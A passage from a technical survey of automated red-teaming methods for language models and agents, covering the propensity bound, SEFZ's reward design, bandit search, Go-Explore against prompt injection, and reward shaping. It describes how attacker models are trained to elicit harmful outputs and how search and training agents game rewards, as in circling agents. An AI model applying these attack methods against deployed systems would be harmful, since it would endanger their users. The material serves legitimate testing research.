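Performance could fall sharply after too many rounds of DPO, as the investigator began to write gibberish. Smaller investigators did surprisingly well. One with a billion parameters succeeded on every exact sentence and on 84% of harmful requests, compared with 100% of harmful requests for an investigator with eight billion parameters.

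### The propensity bound

A target response with fixed wording misses other versions of the same failure. A judge can recognise all of them, but it gives almost every response from a safe model the same low rating. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, combined the two methods in 2025 in the *propensity bound*. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes this as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher says the reason for the bound is sparse reward.

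The method samples responses from a second model, called the *proposal*, that shows the behaviour more often. It then corrects for how unlikely those responses would have been under the original model.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and let S(x, y) be the judge's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tester wants to find prompts with a high average score,

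J(x) = Σ p(y | x) S(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. If S were 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, J would be the probability of failure. Sampling from the original model to estimate J would bring back the problem of sparse feedback.

Let q(y | x) be the probability of the response under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q leaves the sum unchanged, as long as the proposal can produce every response that counts:

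J(x) = Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · S(x, y).

The average is now over responses from the proposal. Each score is multiplied by a weight p/q, where p is the response's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the proposal. The weight is small if the original model is much less likely than the proposal to give that response.

The weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes the average unstable. The remaining step therefore takes logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

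log J(x) ≥ E_q[log S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)],

where E_q is the average over responses from the proposal. The right-hand side can serve as the reward for a prompt. It rises when the proposal's responses score higher with the judge, and when those responses become less surprising to the original model. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the lowest score has to be a small positive number.

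In an invented example, the original model produces a failure in one wording with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal produces each wording half the time, and both score 1, the bound is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal instead produced them three quarters and one quarter of the time, the same proportions as in the original model's failures, the bound would equal the true failure probability.

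A poor proposal makes the bound much looser. If the proposal replaced the less common wording with one that the original model would produce with probability 10⁻²⁰, the bound would drop to about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³, more than ten million times too low. A high bound is therefore good evidence that a prompt works, barring judge or sampling errors, but a low bound may only mean that the proposal fails in ways the original model does not.

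Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators had to write realistic prompts, and they found, among other behaviours, models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue, lists over 1,300 behaviour patterns that automated techniques elicited. Automated investigation therefore finds real problems, but we cannot tell from the number of findings how much the reward contributed.

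### An independent comparison

Burzyński and colleagues compared the propensity bound with two other ways to train an investigator. One used the judge's score against the original model directly. The other, their own method, also used the judge's score but started with a version of the target model fine-tuned to stop refusing. They weakened this fine-tuning one step each time the investigator's average score reached 60 out of 100, until the investigator faced the original model again. The fine-tuned model also served as the proposal for the bound.

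Some investigators trained on one behaviour at a time, in 12 combinations of behaviour and target model. Others trained on eight behaviours together and were then tested on 39 new ones. Only a perfect score of 100 counted as a success. The first row gives the average of the 12 results that Burzyński and colleagues report.

| Training and test | Judge's score only | Propensity bound | Gradual change of target model |
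|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour at a time | 1% | 1% | 24% |
| Eight together, new behaviours, gemma-4-31b-it | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| Eight together, new behaviours, gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The propensity bound worked best when the investigator trained on several behaviours and almost completely failed when it trained on one, which surprised Burzyński and colleagues. In many of the failed runs, the investigator itself refused to write the prompts. For one behaviour, they first fine-tuned the investigator not to refuse, but only one of three runs then found anything. Raising the number of prompts per training step from 64 to 256 produced no successes.

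The use of logarithms may be part of the problem. Raising a probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ earns as much reward as raising it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, although only the second increase would produce a visible failure. An investigator could therefore collect reward for a long time without making a failure likely enough to see. Burzyński and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their proposal also differed from the one in Transluce's work on jailbreaks, which steered the model by supplying the beginning of its reasoning, so their result may not apply to other versions of the bound.

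In the last row of the table, against gpt-oss-120b, the judge's score alone did nearly as well as the bound, probably because some of the eight behaviours were easy enough to give the investigator early successes. A tester looking for several related failures may not need the more complicated reward. All of these figures depend on the judge. When Burzyński and colleagues had other models check a sample of the answers, pairs of judges agreed on success or failure 77.7% to 89.6% of the time, while two runs of the original judge agreed 92.9% of the time.

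### Access and cost

A judge can rate any response that the tester can read. Scoring by likelihood requires the probability that the system under test assigns to text it did not write. Testers can get this probability from open models, but not from services that return only the generated text. The propensity bound requires these probabilities from both models, and the gradual method of Burzyński and colleagues requires access to the target model's weights in order to alter the model.

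One way around this is to search on an open model and try the results on a closed one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues took the prompts they had found for Llama-3.1 8B and tested them on other models. The prompts for harmful requests succeeded 98% of the time on a larger Llama model, but at most 28% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. When they removed real user conversations from the investigator's initial training, the rates fell to 8% on GPT-4o and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

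The likelihood of a fixed response takes the least computation of these scores, because the model only has to read the text once. A rating requires a complete response and a judge to read it, and repeating ratings to reduce noise requires more calls. For the office agent, the session would probably take longer than the rating. The propensity bound requires sampling one or more responses from the proposal, rating each one, and then having both models read each one. In the experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, which used single prompts and answers, a training run cost about $50 for one behaviour and about $200 for several.

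## Success bonuses and the balance between exploiting and exploring

Even with a graded score, a search needs a way to choose its next test. It can exploit, by working on what has scored well so far, or explore, by trying something it has hardly tried. If it only exploits, it may use all its tests rewriting a single near miss, while exploring alone is little better than random sampling. SEFZ is designed to balance the two through its reward, its choice of rewriting method, and the bonuses it gives for violations.

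### Rewarding progress and new behaviour

Li and colleagues add a *novelty score*, μ, to SEFZ's milestone score to measure how much of the behaviour in a trace is new. For each link between two events, SEFZ records a triple of the first event's type, the link's type, and a label on the first event. For example, a triple might record that a tool call handling the user's data triggered another event. The novelty score is the share of a trace's triples that have not appeared in any earlier trace, so if 3 of a trace's 12 triples are new, μ is 0.25.

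The combined reward is

R = 0.7 × ρ + 0.3 × μ,

where ρ is the highest milestone score on any of the skill's goals. The table shows R for several tests of the office agent.

| Test | ρ | μ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sorts files in a familiar way | 1/3 | 0 | 0.23 |
| The agent asks and then deletes, as in earlier tests | 2/3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The agent deletes nothing, but every triple is new | 1/3 | 1 | 0.53 |
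| The agent deletes without asking, in a familiar way | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

A wholly new trace at the first milestone scores higher than a familiar near miss, because complete novelty adds 0.3 to the score and a milestone adds 0.23. If proximity had a weight above 0.75, no amount of novelty could make up for a missed milestone. Li and colleagues chose 0.7 and report no experiments with other values.

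A trace needs to be at least 78% new to outscore the near miss, and such traces soon become rare. SEFZ has four types of event, three types of link and five basic labels, so there are only 60 possible triples, or 240 with the 20 finer labels in the paper's appendix. Once the first few tests have covered the common triples, R is close to 0.7 × ρ.

The novelty term can still help on the plateau at 2/3. SEFZ stores a new request only if it scores above the store's median. Once most stored requests are familiar near misses, another one only ties with the median, so SEFZ discards it. SEFZ still stores a near miss with even one new triple. This keeps the store from filling up with copies, although a new kind of near miss is not necessarily closer to a violation.

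### Thompson sampling

SEFZ chooses its rewriting methods by *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method from 1933 originally meant for dividing patients between treatments in clinical trials. The bandit has five arms. Four are families of rewriting methods, such as those that weaken the user's confirmation. The fifth contains methods aimed at general rules that SEFZ checks for every skill.

For each arm, the program keeps a probability distribution over the arm's average reward, called a *belief*. The belief is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as α + β grows. Each arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In each round, the program

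1. draws a random number from each arm's belief,
2. picks the arm with the highest number and one of its rewriting methods at random,
3. runs the test and gets a reward r,
4. adds r to that arm's α and 1 − r to its β.

Thompson sampling can pick an arm because its average is high or because its success rate is still uncertain. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The first two have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes. The third has had five tries and two successes. Thompson sampling picks the first arm 82% of the time, the third 18%, and the second almost never. The second and third arms have similar averages, but only the third might still turn out to be the best. A rule that explores by picking arms at random, like the one in *AdversaBench*, would waste as many exploratory tests on the second arm as it used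 on the third.

Thompson sampling relies on differences in reward to choose between arms. With a binary signal and ten tests per arm without a failure, the belief about every arm is Beta(1, 11), and the program chooses among them at random. If instead ten tests with one arm had an average graded score of 2/3, and ten with another had an average of 1/3, the beliefs would be Beta(7.67, 4.33) and Beta(4.33, 7.67). If these were the only two arms, the program would pick the higher-scoring one more than nine times in ten, even though no test had produced a failure.

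Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, handle a fractional reward r by flipping a coin that lands on success with probability r, then adding 1 to α for a success or β for a failure. On average, this has the same effect as SEFZ's update. They prove that the total reward lost by not always playing the best arm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

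That guarantee means little for SEFZ. It assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, whereas SEFZ's rewards shrink as novelty wears off and change as the store changes. It also concerns long runs. In the proof, a worse arm counts as settled after 24 ln T/Δ² plays, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the two arms' average rewards. For 50 rounds and a gap of one milestone, that is about 1,700 plays. Thompson sampling usually learns much faster, but the proof does not show that it will do so within 50 rounds.

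SEFZ often has even less time to learn. On the 50-skill sample, it reached its first violation after five rounds on average, which is about one test per arm. After one familiar near miss with one arm and one familiar harmless test with another, the beliefs are Beta(1.47, 1.53) and Beta(1.23, 1.77), which overlap almost entirely. Learning about the arms is therefore unlikely to explain why the version without a bandit needed nine rounds. That version also chose its goals at random, which may have mattered more. According to Li and colleagues, it did worse than the full version mainly on skills that required sustained work on one hard goal.

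### Why a search might pay extra for a failure

A bandit looks for the arm with the highest average reward, and this need not be the arm that produces failures. Suppose a search can work on either of two inputs. Input A always leads to a confirmed deletion, so it always scores 2/3 and never fails. Input B produces the target failure 10% of the time and otherwise scores 1/3. Using the milestone score alone, B's average is

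0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4.

The search will favour A, although only B can give the tester what they want.

A *success bonus* is extra reward for a confirmed failure. If a failure earns b on top of its normal score, B's average becomes 0.4 + 0.1b, which exceeds 2/3 once b is more than about 2.7. If B fails with probability p, the required bonus is

b > 1/(3p) − 2/3.

| How often B fails | Bonus needed for B to overtake A |
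|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 32.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 332.7 |

Rarer failures need a larger bonus, but a bonus of any size has no effect until the first failure. B has a 35% chance of not failing in its first ten tests. If that happens and A has also had ten tests, the beliefs are the same as in the earlier example, Beta(7.67, 4.33) for A and Beta(4.33, 7.67) for B. The search then gives B fewer than one test in ten, and that share keeps falling as long as B does not fail. How much the search explores determines whether it ever finds that B can fail.

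A success bonus is therefore mainly useful for finding further failures. This suits SEFZ, because a skill can have several rules and the way to break one may also work on another. It is less useful to a tester who needs only one failure. Bonuses can also do harm. The *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tested Go-Explore on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, reports that they either reduced exploration or amplified false positives.

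### What SEFZ's bonuses do to its beliefs

SEFZ gives a bonus of 50 for a first violation and 10 for a repeat. Li and colleagues say the purpose is "to amortize sparse rewards", but they do not explain how they chose the amounts or whether "first" means the first for the skill or the first for each rule.

The bonuses do not fit the paper's update rule, which adds 1 − r to β and works when r is between 0 and 1. A first violation earns at least 50.7, so β would fall by at least 49.7. An arm's β of 4 would become −45.7 or lower. Both parameters of a Beta distribution must be positive, and software that samples from one will normally stop with an error if either is not.

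This would happen with every first violation, assuming the beliefs reset for each skill. SEFZ stops testing a skill after 15 rounds without a new violation, and β can grow by at most 1 per round. So β cannot exceed 15 before the first violation, far less than the 49.7 it would lose.

SEFZ evidently ran, so its program must do something else. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain what, and there appears to be no public code to check. Several different changes would make the update work, and they lead to quite different searches.

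The program could clip rewards by treating every value above 1 as 1. The beliefs would stay valid, but most of the bonus would disappear. A familiar violation would earn 1 instead of 0.7, whether the stated bonus was 10 or 50. With SEFZ's weights and no novelty, input A would earn 0.47 on every test, and input B would average 0.31. B would have to fail about 30% of the time to overtake A, compared with 50% without any bonus. Clipping therefore helps somewhat, but not when failures are rare, which is the case the bonus is meant for.

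**Rescaling.** The program could divide all rewards by 51, the largest possible value. A violation then stands out, but a score of 2/3 becomes 0.013 and a score of 1/3 becomes 0.007. After ten tests each, the beliefs about arms with these averages would be Beta(1.13, 10.87) and Beta(1.07, 10.93). Both are almost identical to Beta(1, 11), the belief after ten zeros. Until the first violation, the scores would guide the search barely more than a binary signal would.

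**Adding the bonus to α only.** The program could update the belief with the ordinary reward and then add 50 to α. If an arm produced a wholly new violation on its first test, its belief would go from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(52, 1), with a mean of 0.98. It would take about 50 tests with zero reward, the length of the whole campaign, to bring the mean back to one half. After 15 such tests, when SEFZ would stop if no other arm had found anything new, the mean would still be 0.76. One lucky violation could therefore keep the search on a single family of rewriting methods.

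The program might also leave the bonuses out of the bandit and use them only to decide which requests to store, in which case they would make very little difference. A violation earns at least 0.7 without a bonus, which is usually above the median already, and under a median rule, it doesn't matter how far above the median a request scores.

A smaller bonus would avoid most of these problems. With a bonus of 3, the program could divide all rewards by 4, so that a failure earns 1, a near miss 0.17 and a test that reaches only the first milestone 0.08. Input B would then average 0.175, slightly more than A's 0.167. After ten tests each, the belief would be Beta(2.67, 9.33) for an arm with only near misses and Beta(1.83, 10.17) for one that had reached only the first milestone. These beliefs overlap more than those from unscaled scores, but the bandit can still distinguish the two arms. For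 a failure much rarer than 1 in 10, the tester would again have to choose between a bonus too small to favor inputs like B and graded scores too close together to tell apart easily.

Li and colleagues' ablation never removes the bonuses or the novelty score, so we can't tell from their results whether either one helped.

### Paying less for repeats

Once a search has found a failure, the easiest way to earn another bonus is to make a small change to the same request. SEFZ discourages this by rewarding repeats less, but a repeat still earns 10, while everything short of a violation earns less than 1. A repeat earns about 23 times as much as a familiar near miss.

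Suppose one arm repeats a known violation in half its tests. Another produces a new kind of violation in 1 test out of 50 and earns the full bonus of 50 each time. In all other tests, both arms produce familiar near misses. Leaving the update problem aside, the first arm averages 5.6 and the second averages 1.5. The search would choose the first arm unless the second found new violations in about 1 test out of 10. If repeats earned no bonus, the averages would be 0.58 and 1.5, and the search would choose the second arm.

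SEFZ's preference for goals with low best scores works against this. Each goal is weighted by the inverse of its best score, so goals with best scores of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 get about 18%, 27% and 55% of the total weight. The choice of request therefore tends towards rules that are still unbroken, even though the repeat bonus favours rewriting methods that keep breaking the same rule.

Repeats have some value, because an agent's behaviour varies and a tester should know whether a failure can be reproduced. But the tester can check this without rewarding repeats, by rerunning each finding a fixed number of times and using the rest of the budget to look for new failures.

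### Rewarding different failures

Researchers at OpenAI built the preference for new findings into the reward. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. For each goal, the attacking model writes a series of attacks, five in training and ten in the final evaluation. Its input includes its earlier attacks, and it receives a higher reward for an attack that differs from all of them. The difference score is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attack.

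Beutel and colleagues multiply the parts of the reward, whereas SEFZ adds them. Suppose an attack that copies an earlier success scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference. An original but harmless attack scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.5 for both. All three average 0.5, but the products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25. Multiplication favors attacks that do reasonably well on both measures, which discourages the model from neglecting either one.

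The drawback is that a factor near zero makes the whole product near zero, whatever the other factors are. If every attack scores close to zero for success, the product gives little direction however much the attacks differ. Beutel and colleagues found that factors too close to zero hurt training. They kept the penalty for long attacks, the least important factor, between 0.5 and 1. They had introduced that penalty because the model could make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

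The table shows results for attacks meant to elicit unsafe answers. An attack succeeds if an automatic moderation classifier scores the answer above 0.5. Higher diversity figures mean the attacks are less alike, and the "style" figures exclude differences due to topic.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
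| Training on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Training with a general novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Series of attacks with the difference reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with difference measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training on success alone produced nearly the same attack over and over. Training with the difference reward made the attacks much more varied but lowered the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. This drop doesn't matter if a tester needs only one working attack per goal, because both methods reached 100% when only the best attack in each series was counted.

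However, when Beutel and colleagues checked whether answers met the attack's specific goal, the methods that used series of attacks succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacking model had mostly learned to set off the moderation classifier rather than elicit what it was supposed to. A single-attack version, without the difference reward, met the specific goal 15% of the time. Results also varied widely between training runs. The 69% for the general novelty reward has a margin of 42 points over three runs. The attacks produced with this reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher diversity score.

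These scores compare the text of the attacks, while SEFZ's novelty score compares what the agent did, which is a better guide to whether two failures are different. For example, one request to the office agent might mention a deadline and another a full disk, but both may lead the agent to skip the same question for the same reason, so the developer would have only one fault to repair.

### Go-Explore without a distance score

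A tester who has no usable proximity score must rely on exploration. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* examines this case in the crosswalk scenario. When the reward leaves out the distance between the car and the pedestrian, it distinguishes collision-free tests only by how likely their actions were. A search may then learn to take only likely actions, which rarely cause a mature system to fail.

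In the robot-arm experiment, Go-Explore returned to archived situations by loading saved simulator states, but a black-box simulator may not allow that. The stress-testing version defines each archive entry, called a cell, by the time step and the latest action, rounded. To return to a cell, it replays all the actions that led there. This works only if the simulator always responds the same way to the same actions, and a language-model agent usually doesn't.

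The search picks its next starting cell at random, favoring cells that have a high estimated value or that it has explored little. The estimated value comes from the rewards that followed the cell. The search multiplies this value by a factor that depends on how often it has seen the cell and started from it. The factor is about 4.5 for a cell that it has seen once but never started from, and drops to 1.4 or less after one start. In effect, the search gives nearly every new cell a good chance of being started from once, and then chooses by estimated value.

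The study compared Go-Explore with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions, and with Monte Carlo tree search. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Scenario | Distance in the reward | Time steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 50 | found failures | found failures | found failures |
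| Medium | no | 50 | none | found failures | found failures |
| Hard | no | 100 | none | none | found failures |

The medium and hard scenarios differ only in the length of a time step, which is 0.1 seconds in the medium scenario and 0.05 in the hard one. The hard scenario therefore requires twice as many decisions over the same five seconds, and tree search no longer found a collision.

Unlike the easy scenario, the medium one has no distance term in its reward. It also starts the pedestrian 6 m from the middle of the car's lane instead of 4 m, so average behaviour no longer leads to a collision. No run used the medium scenario with the distance term, so deep reinforcement learning may have failed because it lacked that term, because collisions became rarer, or both. The experiment shows that Go-Explore can work without the distance term, but not how much the term would have helped the other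 methods.

It also shows the limits of a success bonus. The search lost 100,000 points for a test without a collision and none for a test with one, which amounts to a very large bonus for success. Deep reinforcement learning still found no failure in the medium or hard scenario.

The drawback of exploration was that it found failures that were less likely to occur in real use. In the easy scenario, Go-Explore's failures were the least likely, and deep reinforcement learning's were the most likely. In the medium scenario, tree search's failures were more likely than Go-Explore's.

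### Working backwards from a known failure

Go-Explore has a second phase that exploits what the first has found. It uses the *backward algorithm*, which takes a recorded failure and trains a neural network from starting points near the end of the recording. Each time the network can produce a failure from the current starting point, the algorithm moves that point a few steps back towards the beginning, so the network has only a little more to learn at each stage. Starting near the failure resembles the suggestion to start the office agent from a saved session in which it is about to delete a file.

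In the crosswalk study, the backward algorithm improved the failures from every method that had found any. In the easy scenario, it brought the failures from tree search and deep reinforcement learning close to the best possible reward. However, this phase used a batch size of 5,000, ten times that of the first phase, and no method got the same extra computation without the backward algorithm. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

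In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used the algorithm to save time in slow, detailed simulators. They searched for a collision in a simpler, faster simulator, then replayed it in the detailed one and started training ten steps before the end. Each time a batch of tests contained a failure, the starting point moved back four steps. If it moved back five times in a row without a failure, they rejected the original collision as a product of the simple simulator's inaccuracy.

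They compared this with a search that ran only in the detailed simulator. The table shows simulation steps rather than the number of tests, because tests that start near the end are shorter than full ones. In the fourth column, the network started with what it had learned in the simple simulator.

| What the simple simulator left out | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, with earlier learning | Simple steps beforehand |
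|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of every five time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| All but one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| The filter that smooths sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| A realistic laser-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The backward algorithm saves many steps in the detailed simulator, but it also needs steps in the simple one. In the first row, it needed 45,360 steps in total without earlier learning, slightly more than the direct search. In the third row, it needed 130,600, nearly three times as many. It saves time there only if a step in the simple simulator takes less than about 23% as long as a detailed one.

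The difference in running time can be much greater with an industrial simulator. Koren and colleagues also tried the method on NVIDIA's DriveSim, where it found a failure in 4,060 steps, or 10 hours. The preparatory search had used 265,450 steps in the simple simulator, which would have taken about 27 days at DriveSim's pace. They did not run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison, and the car used the same simple driving model as in the other experiments.

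Starting from a previously trained network was faster in every case in the table where it was possible. But Koren and colleagues also saw several unlisted cases where the trained network found no failures and a fresh one did. They suspect that the trained network had settled into a narrow range of actions and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the trained network first and starting with a fresh one if it finds no failures.

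The method is also biased toward failures similar to the one it starts with. A failure in the detailed simulator is harder to find this way if nothing similar happens in the simple one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want one likely and instructive failure. For a tester who wants many different failures of the office agent, working backwards from one recorded deletion would be a poor use of the whole budget.

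### Ignoring the goal

Go-Explore still uses rewards to choose among its cells, while *novelty search* removes the goal from the score. It keeps tests that behave differently from earlier ones, and the oracle only checks whether any of the kept tests failed. In SEFZ, this would mean changing the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0 and 1.

A novelty score can help because a proximity score can lead the search into a dead end. In a maze, a robot that always moves closer to the exit may get stuck behind a wall right next to it, because the way out first leads away from the exit. A robot that looks for places it has not visited will eventually leave the dead end. The search for failures in the office agent could get stuck in a similar way. Requests such as "Delete notes.txt" quickly reach 2/3, but the agent may always ask for confirmation before obeying them. A request to write a backup script might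 eventually lead to an unconfirmed deletion, but the script deletes nothing at first and scores only 1/3. A novelty score would reward the script simply because the agent had not written one before.

Pure novelty search can miss the target failure because a system can behave in countless new ways that have nothing to do with it. In the robot-arm experiment, an algorithm that received extra rewards for reaching new situations never placed the object on a shelf. Pure novelty search therefore suits cases where the system has a small range of possible behaviours or where the measure of behaviour leaves out most irrelevant differences.

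SEFZ's measure does leave out most of them, but it has a weakness in the running example. An unconfirmed deletion differs from a confirmed one mainly in lacking the question to the user. If earlier tests included confirmed deletions, every triple in the trace of an unconfirmed deletion may have appeared before, and its novelty score would be 0. A search that used novelty alone would then discard the request that caused the failure, even though the oracle had recorded the failure. A tester could fix this by adding a label for deletions without a prior confirmation, but that would put the goal back into the score.

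## How partial-progress scores mislead a search

A search optimizes for the score it is given, and a partial-progress score is only a proxy for the target failure. The score can rise while the failure becomes less likely, or stay flat while the search gets closer to the failure. It can also reward the same step repeatedly, or reward failures that never happened.

### Scores that lead away from the failure

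Suppose a tester scores requests by how many files the office agent proposes to delete, assuming that bigger deletions are more dangerous. The agent may be more likely to ask first when a deletion is big. The chances in the table are invented.

| Files the agent proposes to delete | Chance that it deletes them without asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 |
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 |

When a search goes from one file to 30, its score increases 30-fold even though the target failure becomes 500 times rarer.

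This score is useful at the start, because an agent that proposes no deletion cannot fail. It becomes misleading only after the first file. Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in work by Khalaf and colleagues on language models that choose among their outputs using an imperfect reward. True performance first improves and then declines, and Khalaf and colleagues propose a way to estimate where to stop.

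Rerunning requests from several score levels, as with milestones and ratings, can reveal the turning point. A hundred reruns at each level would produce about five failures with one file and probably none with 30, which is enough to show that this score is misleading. When the last step is much rarer, no level would produce any failures. Keeping some requests from every level in the store is then safer, because the search can go back to the one-file requests.

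Another precaution is to keep different scores separate. Yang and colleagues note that trainers usually combine several aims in a fixed weighted sum, and they suggest Pareto methods as an alternative. In a search, such a method would keep every request that no other request beats on all the scores. A one-file request that led to unusual behaviour could then stay in the store even if the 30-file requests had higher totals.

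### Plateaus

A plateau in the score wastes tests but doesn't send the search in the wrong direction. SEFZ's near misses form a plateau because they all score 2/3. The scale problem creates another whenever the smaller margin hides progress on the larger one.

A search can also plateau because of how it records what is new. The *Large Empirical Case Study*, the January 2026 test of Go-Explore on GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024), looked for cases in which instructions hidden in files, emails or web pages take control of an agent. A tester using Go-Explore must decide which situations share an archive entry. If situations are described only by the tools the agent used, all refusals look alike, because an agent that refuses uses no tools. According to the study, 96% of harmful requests ended up in a single entry.

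To address this, the study used a more detailed description that also covered the tools' inputs and outputs and the last three messages. It compared the two descriptions on five random seeds, the numbers that initialise a search's random choices, and counted as a finding any run that set off an automatic detector. The simple description averaged 1.8 findings per seed and the detailed one averaged 4.6. But the whole difference comes from one seed, on which the simple description produced 2 findings and the detailed one produced 16. Across the other four seeds, each description produced a total of 7.

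A plausible reason the extra detail did not help more is that, under the detailed description, two requests with different wording count as different situations even if the agent refuses both in the same way. This breaks the tie, but based on what the user wrote rather than how close the agent came to complying.

### Rewards that a searcher can collect again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

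Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a simple example. An agent loses 1 point for each step it takes and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. An agent with unlimited time does best by repeating this forever.

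Yang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which discusses this agent, suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the circling. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) warn that a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball may receive so much reward for touching it that scoring goals hardly matters.

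The office agent could produce the same result. Suppose a search gives 1 point for every call to the deletion tool and 10 more for an unconfirmed deletion. A single unconfirmed deletion then scores 11, while an agent that asks about each of 30 files and then deletes them one by one scores 30 without breaking any rule. SEFZ avoids this because each milestone counts only once per trace.

Changing how the rewards combine is another option. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues traced much of the gaming of step-by-step rewards to adding them up. Cheng and colleagues instead value each step by the smallest reward that follows it, so a long series of good steps cannot make up for one bad one. This works less well in a search for rare failures, because if the final step earns 0 in almost every test, the minimum is almost always 0 too, and the feedback is sparse again.

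### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that cannot cause this kind of circling. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = dΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

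Here d is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With d = 1, the extra reward equals the change in potential, so a step that lowers the potential subtracts as much reward as the opposite step adds.

In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions on the way to the goal are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the potentials.

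A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Ng and colleagues prove that adding this extra reward does not change which policies are best. They also prove that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

For tests that end after a finite number of steps, a short derivation shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a test passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

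[dΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + d[dΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + d^(N−1)[dΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})].

The term dΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −dΦ(s₁) from the next, d²Φ(s₂) cancels −d²Φ(s₂), and so on along the whole chain. Only the two ends remain:

d^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). No action can change the starting state, so every policy's average total reward shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any later state. Ng and colleagues' own proof, which Klassen sets out, starts from the equation linking an action's value to that of the state it leads to, and also covers tasks without a fixed end.

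The zero at the end is essential when a test can end in more than one way. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 100 and one with a reward of zero. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000, the last step scores 100 + 10d for the first ending and 1,000d for the second. The learner then prefers the zero-reward ending whenever d is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state a test stops, even if only a time limit stopped it. A test that passes through the same state and continues can still use the state's normal potential.

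### Why the theorem does not help when a search compares whole tests

For the office agent, a tester could set the potential to 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has planned a deletion, 2 once it has called the deletion tool on a real file, and 0 again at the end. With d = 1, the extra rewards are as follows.

| Test | Extra reward at each change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only sorts files | none | 0 |
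| It plans a deletion and drops the plan | +1, −1 | 0 |
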